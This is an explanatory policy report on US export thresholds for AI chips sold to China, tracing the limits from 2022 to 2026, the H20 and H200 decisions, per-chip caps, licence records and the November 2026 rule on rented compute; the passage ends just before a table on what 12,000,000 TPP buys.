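# US export thresholds for AI chips: are they consistent, and do the smuggling and substitution arguments hold?

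## What do the US controls on AI chips restrict, and what are they meant to achieve?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, including the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and applies the rules. The rules also cover chipmaking machinery and, since December 2024, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that manufacturers package beside an AI chip. BIS has changed the threshold for chips several times, sometimes tightening it and sometimes loosening it.

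*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that computing power, or compute, has some practical advantages over data and software as a target for controls. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. A government can keep advanced chips away from particular buyers. The number of operations a chip performs is also a rough, countable proxy for what an AI developer can do with it.

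### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with an input. To train a model, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text or other data, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce that error, repeating the process for weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to produce an answer without changing them. A developer trains a given model once or a few times but runs it for every request.

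Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. An AI chip does hundreds of trillions of these operations a second by doing many at once, and that speed usually determines how long training takes.

When a chip runs a model, the bottleneck is often how fast it can read from memory. A language model typically generates its answer one fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each fragment. Suppose the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 5,000 gigabytes a second. It can read all the weights 50 times a second, so one user receives at most about 50 fragments a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators partly compensate by serving many users with each read. A chip with fast memory but mediocre arithmetic speed can therefore be good for running models even if it is a poor choice for training them.

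The links between chips also matter, because developers split the training of a leading model across many thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Slow links leave expensive processors idle. With good links, a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity, floor space and engineering effort. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) describes computing, memory and networking together as the backbone of AI systems. If controls limit only one of the three, a buyer can compensate with the others.

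### How BIS scores a chip

BIS measures speed by total processing performance, or TPP. In its October 2023 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it as follows:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips usually work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts the different formats on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. The rule uses a chip's highest score across formats and excludes speeds the chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data.

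The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the chip's score is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. This is more than three times the threshold in the 2023 rule, which covered any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more, whatever its size.

A speed limit alone has an obvious hole. A seller can offer several small, efficient chips that together do the work of one forbidden chip. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the logic circuitry made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Take a data-centre chip that scores 2,400:

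| Area (mm²) | Performance density | Treatment for China under the 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 6.0 | Licence required |
| 800 | 3.0 | Seller notifies BIS and may ship if BIS does not object within 25 days |
| 1,600 | 1.5 | Below the control |

Neither score takes any account of memory or of links between chips.

### From a listed chip to a licence

When BIS puts a chip on its control list (AI chips have the entry number 3A090), it requires a licence to send the chip to certain destinations rather than banning it. China is one of them because it is under a US arms embargo. US jurisdiction extends to many chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

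How officials decide a licence application depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless there is an exceptional reason to grant it. Case-by-case review carries no presumption either way.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, along with other chips that score below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The applicant must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that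 an independent American laboratory will test each shipment. It must also declare the speed of the chip's links, though BIS set no limit on that speed. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

Besides a chip's destination, BIS considers its end user (who will have it) and its end use (what it will be used for). A company headquartered in China also needs a licence for its data centres in other countries, because BIS feared in 2023 that Chinese firms would train their models abroad. On end use, the H200 policy excludes military, nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons purposes, and a rule of November 2026 extends licensing to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

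BIS has to inspect in person to check any of this after a sale. If a foreign government stalls the inspection, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List after 60 days, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the October 2022 measures. That listing brings extra paperwork and rules out licence exceptions. A further 60-day process can lead to the Entity List, BIS's main list of restricted parties.

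### What the controls are for

Officials have given several reasons, and the list has grown. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security named weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and warned that China wanted AI in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. It also cited the 2018 export control law, which ties national security to American leadership in technology. By November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) included cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. (It writes "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order.)

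These aims call for different kinds of limit.

Capping a country's total supply of chips would do little to prevent direct military use. An intelligence unit may need only a modest number of chips to run a model on intercepted messages, and an army can probably get priority access to whatever chips its country has. The limit therefore has to apply to each chip and each buyer, as the 3A090 entry and the bans on military end users do.

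Weapons design is more demanding. If the concern is that a laboratory will train a very capable model or run enormous simulations, the natural limit is per cluster, because the work depends on how much compute the laboratory can join together. The November 2026 rule includes a limit of this kind. It applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also counts linked sites together. A per-chip limit hinders this work only indirectly, by making the cluster bigger and more expensive.

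Cyber operations and disinformation depend more on how many copies of a model can run at once, and those copies can be spread across a hundred small sites. A cap on a country's total computing power would address this, while limits on individual chips or clusters do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included a similar measure in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, but the quotas applied to a middle tier of countries and not to China, which faced refusal anyway. The regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026 still required exporters to add up the TPP of every chip bound for a country with such an allocation. BIS never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November.

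No fixed number can express the goal of keeping a lead in AI, because a lead is relative. If American compute doubles, Chinese compute can double too without changing the ratio. The January 2026 policy includes a relative limit. To keep the buyer's country from exceeding the United States in computing capability or supply, BIS capped the total TPP of a given chip exported to China and Macau at half the total shipped to American customers. A seller that has delivered 100,000 H200s in the United States could therefore export at most 50,000 to China and Macau.

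Another aim is to support US industry, which, taken alone, would favour selling China as many chips as it will buy. When BIS relaxed its licence review for H200 exports to China, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that President Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

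An official could defend a per-chip limit as an easily checked stand-in for all the other limits, because an inspector can read a data sheet but cannot see what a country does with its computers. But Ansari points out that export controls rest on the assumption that somebody can verify the end use after the sale, spot chips passing through third countries and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips. The controls do not themselves provide the means to do any of this.

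### Four disputes about the controls

The controls are consistent if one principle explains which chip exports BIS has allowed and refused. That principle would be a compute-security threshold, meaning a level of computing power above which supplying a rival is too dangerous. BIS would treat chips of similar power alike and move the threshold only when the danger changed. It might well have to move it, since the compute behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months, according to a figure Ansari cites. Alternatively, BIS may have set its limits in response to trade bargaining, commercial pressure or a changing mix of aims.

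The smuggling argument concerns leakage, which is restricted compute that reaches China despite the controls. Some leakage is diversion, where a lawful buyer passes chips on to a forbidden one. Because of this risk, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026. Opponents of the controls conclude from the smuggling that China gets the chips anyway and American companies merely lose the sales, while supporters conclude that the chips must be scarce in China and that BIS should enforce the controls more strictly.

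The substitution argument, which dates from the start of the controls, is that Chinese chips will replace the American ones. In comments on the October 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it shared the concern about putting American firms at a disadvantage. The argument combines the claim that China can make enough chips to cover what it cannot buy with the claim that the controls speed this up by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. People who accept the second claim often want to keep selling to China so that its developers go on depending on American hardware.

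A final argument against the controls is that China will get round them sooner or later, so they are not worth keeping. Ansari describes several developments that could help it do so, including algorithms that need less compute for the same result and methods for spreading training over many sites. Controlling the hardware is practicable only because advanced chipmaking is concentrated in a few places, and that may not last either. Defenders of the controls can accept all of this and reply that the controls still give the United States time. The disagreement is then over how much time, and what the United States can do with it.

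## Which AI chips has Washington allowed and refused China since 2022?

BIS has published three sets of per-chip limits for China, in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2026. In between, it stopped exports of one chip by letter and then agreed to license them. Nvidia responded to the first two sets of limits by building chips for China that fell just under them, and each time BIS later restricted those chips too.

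The table lists the main decisions. TPP is 16 times each chip's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, and link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others over the maker's own connections. Nvidia makes all of these chips except the MI325X, made by its American competitor AMD. The H20 figures are the commonly reported ones, because Nvidia built that chip for China and did not advertise its specifications widely.

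| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Date | Decision for China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 | October 2022 | Licence required |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 | October 2022 | Licence required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 | October 2022 | Outside the limits, no licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 | October 2022 | Outside the limits, no licence needed |
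| A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 | October 2023 | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 | October 2023 | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | October 2023 | Outside the limits, no licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | April 2025 | Licence required, sales stop |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | July–August 2025 | Licences available, 15% of revenue to the US government |
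| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 | December 2025–January 2026 | Case-by-case review, 25% tariff |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | 896 | December 2025–January 2026 | Case-by-case review, 25% tariff |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | 1,800 | January 2026 | Presumption of denial continues |

### October 2022: speed and links

BIS does not need to publish a rule to stop a sale. It can write to a company and tell it that a particular product now needs a licence. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about the A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, and the newer H100. The October 2022 rule made the restriction general. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these tests:

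- a speed score of at least 4,800, worked out in the same way as TPP
- a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting memory

The A100 scores 4,992 and has links of 600, so it only just met both. BIS seems to have drawn the line around it.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had pursued its military aims by restricting only a few leading technologies, to avoid undercutting American technology or interfering unduly with trade. A link test suits that approach fairly well because it mainly affects buyers who want to join thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

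The rule covered only chips that met both its processing-speed and link-speed tests, so Nvidia could exempt a chip by slowing its links and changing nothing else. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in early 2023, with the H100's links cut from 900 to 400. It needed no licence, even though its processing-speed score was still more than three times the limit.

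An H800 runs a model that fits on one chip just as fast as an H100 does, but training across many chips is slower because the links between H800s are slower. Engineers can hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while the data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and designed its training software around the slow links.

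### October 2023: speed and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that other firms would give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rule was so hard to understand, but agreed to simplify the calculation for chips and discussed new limits at length with its industry advisory committees.

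The October 2023 rule dropped the link test, so a chip could no longer escape by having slow links. In its place BIS used TPP together with performance density. The limits for data-centre chips have two levels. A chip needs a licence if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

A lower level covers chips that a seller may be able to ship after notifying BIS:

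- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The A800 and H800 exceeded the first limit on speed alone. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for China. It cited the same military concerns as in 2022 and said the new limits would address them better.

Exporters had asked for more warning of changes to the export rules. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS announced the new rule on 17 October 2023 and set it to take effect a month later. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply the licence requirement to its chips immediately.

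Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It belongs to the Hopper generation, like the H100 and H200, but Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H100's. This gave it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip of its speed would be controlled. The H20 was therefore outside every combination on the list.

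The 2023 limits did not cover memory or the links between chips, and Nvidia reduced neither in the H20. It has the same 900-gigabyte-per-second links as the H100, and its memory is faster. If a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 may therefore well answer a single user sooner, though it is much worse for training.

### The H20, stopped and released in 2025

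The Trump administration inherited an argument over whether to ban the H20, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). In April 2025 the government told Nvidia, again by letter, that the H20 now needed a licence for China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two, regardless of its TPP. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD's equivalent, the MI308, came under the same restriction.

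The H20 had complied with the published limits, but BIS stopped it because of qualities those limits did not cover. BIS did not publish new limits, so a company designing its next chip for China could only compare it with the H20 and guess whether it would be allowed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

Three months later the administration relented and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The licence requirement stayed in force, but the government was now willing to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should want Chinese developers to keep using American technology. Neither reason addresses the April concern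 about supercomputers. Khawam sees these reversals as a break with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China. The government had not published a regulation establishing the arrangement, as Nvidia told its investors later that month. The arrangement was also legally questionable, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

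By then Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy the H20, so American permission did not lead to many sales.

### The H200 and the limits of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and that the government would take 25% of sales. The announcement excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the Rubin generation after them.

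The government collects the 25% as an import tariff, which avoids an open tax on exports. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, so they would not normally need to pass through the United States on the way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that under the new arrangement they do, and the tariff is due when they arrive. The licensing rule also favors this route, since the easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. Khawam notes that critics have still questioned whether the tariff is legal.

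The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its part of the policy five weeks after the announcement. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must be below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial. The bandwidth figure covers both memory packaged beside the chip and ordinary memory elsewhere on the board, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving some of the memory further away. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,918, less than half a percent under the limit. As with the A100 in 2022, BIS seems to have chosen the products before setting the threshold.

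The H100 is below both of the rule's limits, though the rule does not name it and some accounts have placed it above them. It has the same TPP as the H200, 15,832, and slower memory, at 3,350 gigabytes a second against 4,800. BIS also states that the policy extends to chips less advanced than the H200. An exporter can therefore apply to sell H100s on the same terms as H200s.

A new chip designed for China would have more trouble qualifying. The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The regulatory text gives no cut-off date, but it limits exports of any chip to China to half of that chip's American sales. Nvidia therefore could not sell another chip designed for China, as it did with the H20, unless it also found American customers for it.

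To get case-by-case review at all, the exporter has to meet conditions on supply, testing and the customer.

On supply, it must promise not to delay American orders and certify that making chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. The second promise is harder to check. Factory capacity for advanced chips is scarce, and whether an American order would otherwise have filled a production slot depends on what the manufacturer and its other customers would have done.

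The American laboratory that tests each shipment must be free of Chinese control and have no financial interest in the sale. It tests a sample it chooses itself and confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed are no higher than the exporter declared. The exporter must also explain any change in specifications since the chip's launch. These are sound precautions against a seller understating what a chip can do.

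Under the customer conditions, the Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The exporter must also verify that the weights of models trained on the chips will not go to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Many Chinese developers publish their models for free download, but this condition, read literally, would stop them from doing so with a model trained on rented H200s.

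An application without these certifications goes back to a presumption of denial, and one with them can still fail.

Khawam reports strong doubts about the customer conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, consider them very difficult to verify, because a buyer can move chips once they are in China and the likeliest buyers have links with the Chinese military. The US Defense Department lists Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, as a Chinese military company. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that no policy can both allow these sales and protect national security, and he would ban all AI chip exports to China. The doubts about verification seem well founded, because an American laboratory can measure a chip before it leaves the United States, but after delivery BIS depends largely on the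 buyer's own records.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) ties the rule directly to the president's announcement. In the same statement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The rule refers to keeping the United States technologically superior but gives no calculation to justify setting the limit at 21,000. Khawam reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, relied on the substitution argument, pointing to the market share that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon had gained under strict controls.

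Chips have moved slowly under the new policy. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in a single quarter but stopped in November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Beijing had been turning away most deliveries. The US government still permits the sales.

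The rule BIS issued that same month covers rented computing power and exports to third countries. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main provisions includes no change to January's per-chip limits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which shows how far decisions about chips have moved outside BIS.

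### Blackwell and the AI Overwatch Act

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. The B200, one of its main products, has more than twice the TPP of an H200 and exceeds both January limits. BIS has not banned Blackwell by name. The refusal consists of a presumption of denial and the president's stated policy, and either could change quickly. BIS issued the January rule without advance notice or public comment, as the 2018 law allows, and the rule took effect the day it was published.

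The AI Overwatch Act would put the refusal into law. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect. Republican Senator Jim Banks leads the Senate version, with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, as co-sponsor. Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate in 2025, but Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

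The Overwatch Act sorts chips into "covered" and "restricted" ones. PRIA's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a summary of the Senate bill as Banks introduced it, lists a chip as covered at a TPP of 4,800, at 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The 2023 rule uses the same figures. The bill adds separate triggers for memory and link speed. In the House version, according to PRIA, the memory trigger is 1,400 gigabytes a second. The H20 reads memory at almost three times that rate, so the bill would cover it even though its arithmetic is too slow for any of the TPP triggers.

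The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence for covered chips. Congress could then pass a resolution to block the sale, which the president could veto. Khawam points out that the bill copies the procedure for arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s without ultimately blocking a sale. Committee chairs influence arms sales mostly at an earlier stage, when the State Department consults them privately and usually holds back if one objects. The bill would therefore probably affect H200 sales mainly by delaying and publicising them.

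The bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence for restricted chips. A chip is restricted if its TPP reaches 21,000, the same figure as in the January rule, or if its density exceeds a high limit. For chips that come onto the market after 1 January 2026, the TPP threshold is only 4,800. An H200 could therefore still get a licence, while a chip launched in 2027 with a third of its speed could not. The lower threshold is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limit, though treating the slower chip more strictly looks perverse as a judgement of danger.

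As introduced, the Senate bill would also cancel existing licences for these chips. Commerce would refuse all new applications until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a national strategy for AI, and BIS could not change the technical limits for another 24 months.

The sponsors have since softened the ban, at least in its length. In May 2026 they promised that the most capable chips would not reach adversaries "under any circumstances" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). By July, when Senator Jim Banks got the bill into the Senate's annual defence bill, the ban ran for 18 months, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Banks now presented the bill as support for President Trump's policy, including the H200 rule. In January Sacks had publicly agreed with a critic who called the House version an attack on the president's authority.

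Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the bill the last approval it needed on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Shortly afterwards he opened a hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls. The bill still bars Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to object to other sales, though negotiators may have changed the detailed limits. On 9 December it was in the House's final version of the defence bill, with two other bills on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described Congress as on course to pass the package within days.

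## How much American computing power may a Chinese company buy or rent?

BIS has never set an overall limit on the American compute each Chinese company can get. The amount depends mostly on how the company gets it. Exporting H200s to a company in China requires a licence, which states how many chips it covers. If the company rents chips in another country, the rental itself needs no licence unless the amount exceeds a limit that BIS introduced in November 2026. A Chinese-owned company can buy chips inside the United States without an export licence.

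### The 50% cap on each chip

Under the January 2026 rule, exports of each qualifying chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts from the chip's first commercial delivery to an American customer to the date of the licence application, so the limit is based on a running total rather than an annual quota.

Nvidia had been selling the H200 in the United States since 2024, and all those deliveries counted towards the allowance from the first day of the policy. Once American customers move on to Blackwell, the allowance stops growing but never shrinks. Chips that American companies install in data centres abroad do not count, which lowers the allowance somewhat.

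Each product has its own cap. If American customers had received a million H200s and a million H100s, Nvidia could apply to send China 500,000 of each, and AMD would have a separate allowance for the MI325X. For the chips they count, the caps should easily keep China below the United States, because American customers also get Blackwell chips. But the caps don't count chips that Chinese companies rent, smuggle or make at home, so they don't determine the ratio between the two countries' total computing power.

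### What the licences allow

The January rule sets no limit for any one buyer. Officials set limits licence by licence, and for most of 2026 the public knew them only from press reports, which gave a ceiling of 75,000 H200s for each approved customer.

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26%. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Alibaba's total matches the earlier reports, but Tencent's is twice as high, perhaps because BIS counted its subsidiaries as separate customers.

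If all the approved chips were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP, and the 50% cap would require American customers to have received at least 1.76 million H200s. The records also cover AMD chips, so the real requirement would be spread over several products.

The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips...* (2026), so the earliest came before BIS published its new policy, possibly for older chips such as the H20. The entries carry the label "Approved, not shipped", so they show what Washington was willing to sell, not what arrived. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that very few H200s had reached China by July, two months after the last approval in the records.

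Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all approved buyers, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. A company on the list can still qualify to buy H200s. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for a military end user, but the export regulations define that term separately, and the January rule does not refer to the Defense Department's list.

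The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some of the approvals were granted over other agencies' objections. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy normally review such applications alongside Commerce and can appeal decisions they disagree with.

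None of this establishes that a particular buyer failed the conditions, but it matters for quantity because, below the 50% cap, case-by-case review leaves the number of chips to officials' judgement. The same rule would have allowed them to approve 150,000 chips for Tencent or none. If one official can hurry the review, the other agencies have less say in that decision.

### The same chip in different places

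BIS treats an H200 differently depending on where it starts, where it ends up and who owns the buyer.

| Sale of an H200 | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| From the United States to a company in China | Licence required, case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| From a third country to a company in China | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| From one company in China to another | Licence required, presumption of denial |
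| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| Inside the United States, to a Chinese-owned company | No export, so no export licence |

The first two rows differ because the laboratory test and the 25% tariff both require the chips to pass through the United States.

The treatment of foreign subsidiaries is harder to explain. Alibaba may get a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou, but its Singapore subsidiary would probably be refused one for the same chip, even though American officials would presumably find it easier to inspect a site in Singapore than one under Chinese jurisdiction. The 50% cap counts only exports to China and Macau, so chips sold to subsidiaries elsewhere would escape it. That is one argument for the stricter treatment, but BIS could have counted those chips towards the cap instead.

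Read literally, the January rule's introduction applies the presumption of denial to every buyer headquartered in China, including those inside China, which would cancel the new policy. The regulatory text avoids this by applying the presumption only to "all other applications". The Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries on 31 May 2026, and in November it described the licence requirement for these subsidiaries as already in force.

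Export controls apply when goods leave the country or change hands abroad, so they do not cover sales inside the United States. Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) pointed out on 4 December, after the new rule on renting had taken effect. A Chinese developer could in principle use Blackwell chips in Virginia that no exporter could expect to send to Shanghai. The chip thresholds would not apply to such a project, though the government has other ways to obstruct it, including its powers over some foreign investments.

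### Renting before November 2026

Until November, a Chinese company could also rent the chips it could not buy. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS said that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the export regulations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this and related opinions, which is that a foreign customer who uses software on somebody else's server, without downloading it or receiving any code, licence key or controlled technology, has not received an export.

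That position was reasonable in 2009, when few people thought of rented computing as a substitute for owning a supercomputer. But it had an odd result once BIS began restricting AI chips, because a company in Malaysia could import Blackwell chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing. The customer could then train a model on them and download the weights, which are usually what it wanted the chips for.

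Many people concluded that BIS lacked the legal power to close this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give it that power. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. The bill had not become law by early December.

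The November rule avoids the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. BIS has long required licences for goods when the exporter knows the buyer will put them to a forbidden use. The new rule adds supplying a large amount of compute to Chinese companies to the list of such uses. According to Wiley Rein, this narrows the 2009 opinion without entirely overturning it.

### How the November 2026 rule works

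The rule applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

1. An exporter is about to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States. It must find out whom the data centre serves, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers.
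2. If it knows that the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, it needs a licence. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking.
3. Linked data centres count as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
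4. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after its chips arrive, the owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.
5. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption that it will refuse.

Suppose an operator in Japan has 3,000 H200s. It rents 500 to a Chinese AI developer, 300 to a Chinese games company and 200 to a Chinese online shop that uses them to recommend products. The developer and the games company together use about 12.7 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence, although neither customer exceeds the limit alone. This assumes that BIS counts all the Chinese customers at a site together, as Morrison Foerster's account suggests. Wiley Rein describes the limit as applying to compute supplied to "an entity", which could mean that BIS counts each customer separately. The limit would then be much looser.

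The online shop's 200 chips need no licence because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS does not consider this software a comparable threat to national security. That is probably right about the software, but a company that rents a thousand chips to rank videos could use the same chips at night to train a language model, and detecting this would depend on the operator.

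Normally, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content falls outside the regulations. The rule also removes this exemption for a server if its maker knows that it is going to a data centre above the limit.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". They already have their current chips, so the main threat is that they will not be able to buy more. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made contestable claims about whether some earlier data centres with Chinese customers were legal. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may have to contest those claims.

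### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

An H200 scores 15,832 TPP, so 757 of them total 11,984,824 TPP, and a 758th would put a data centre over the limit. The table shows the same calculation for other chips, using a score of roughly 36,000 for the B200.
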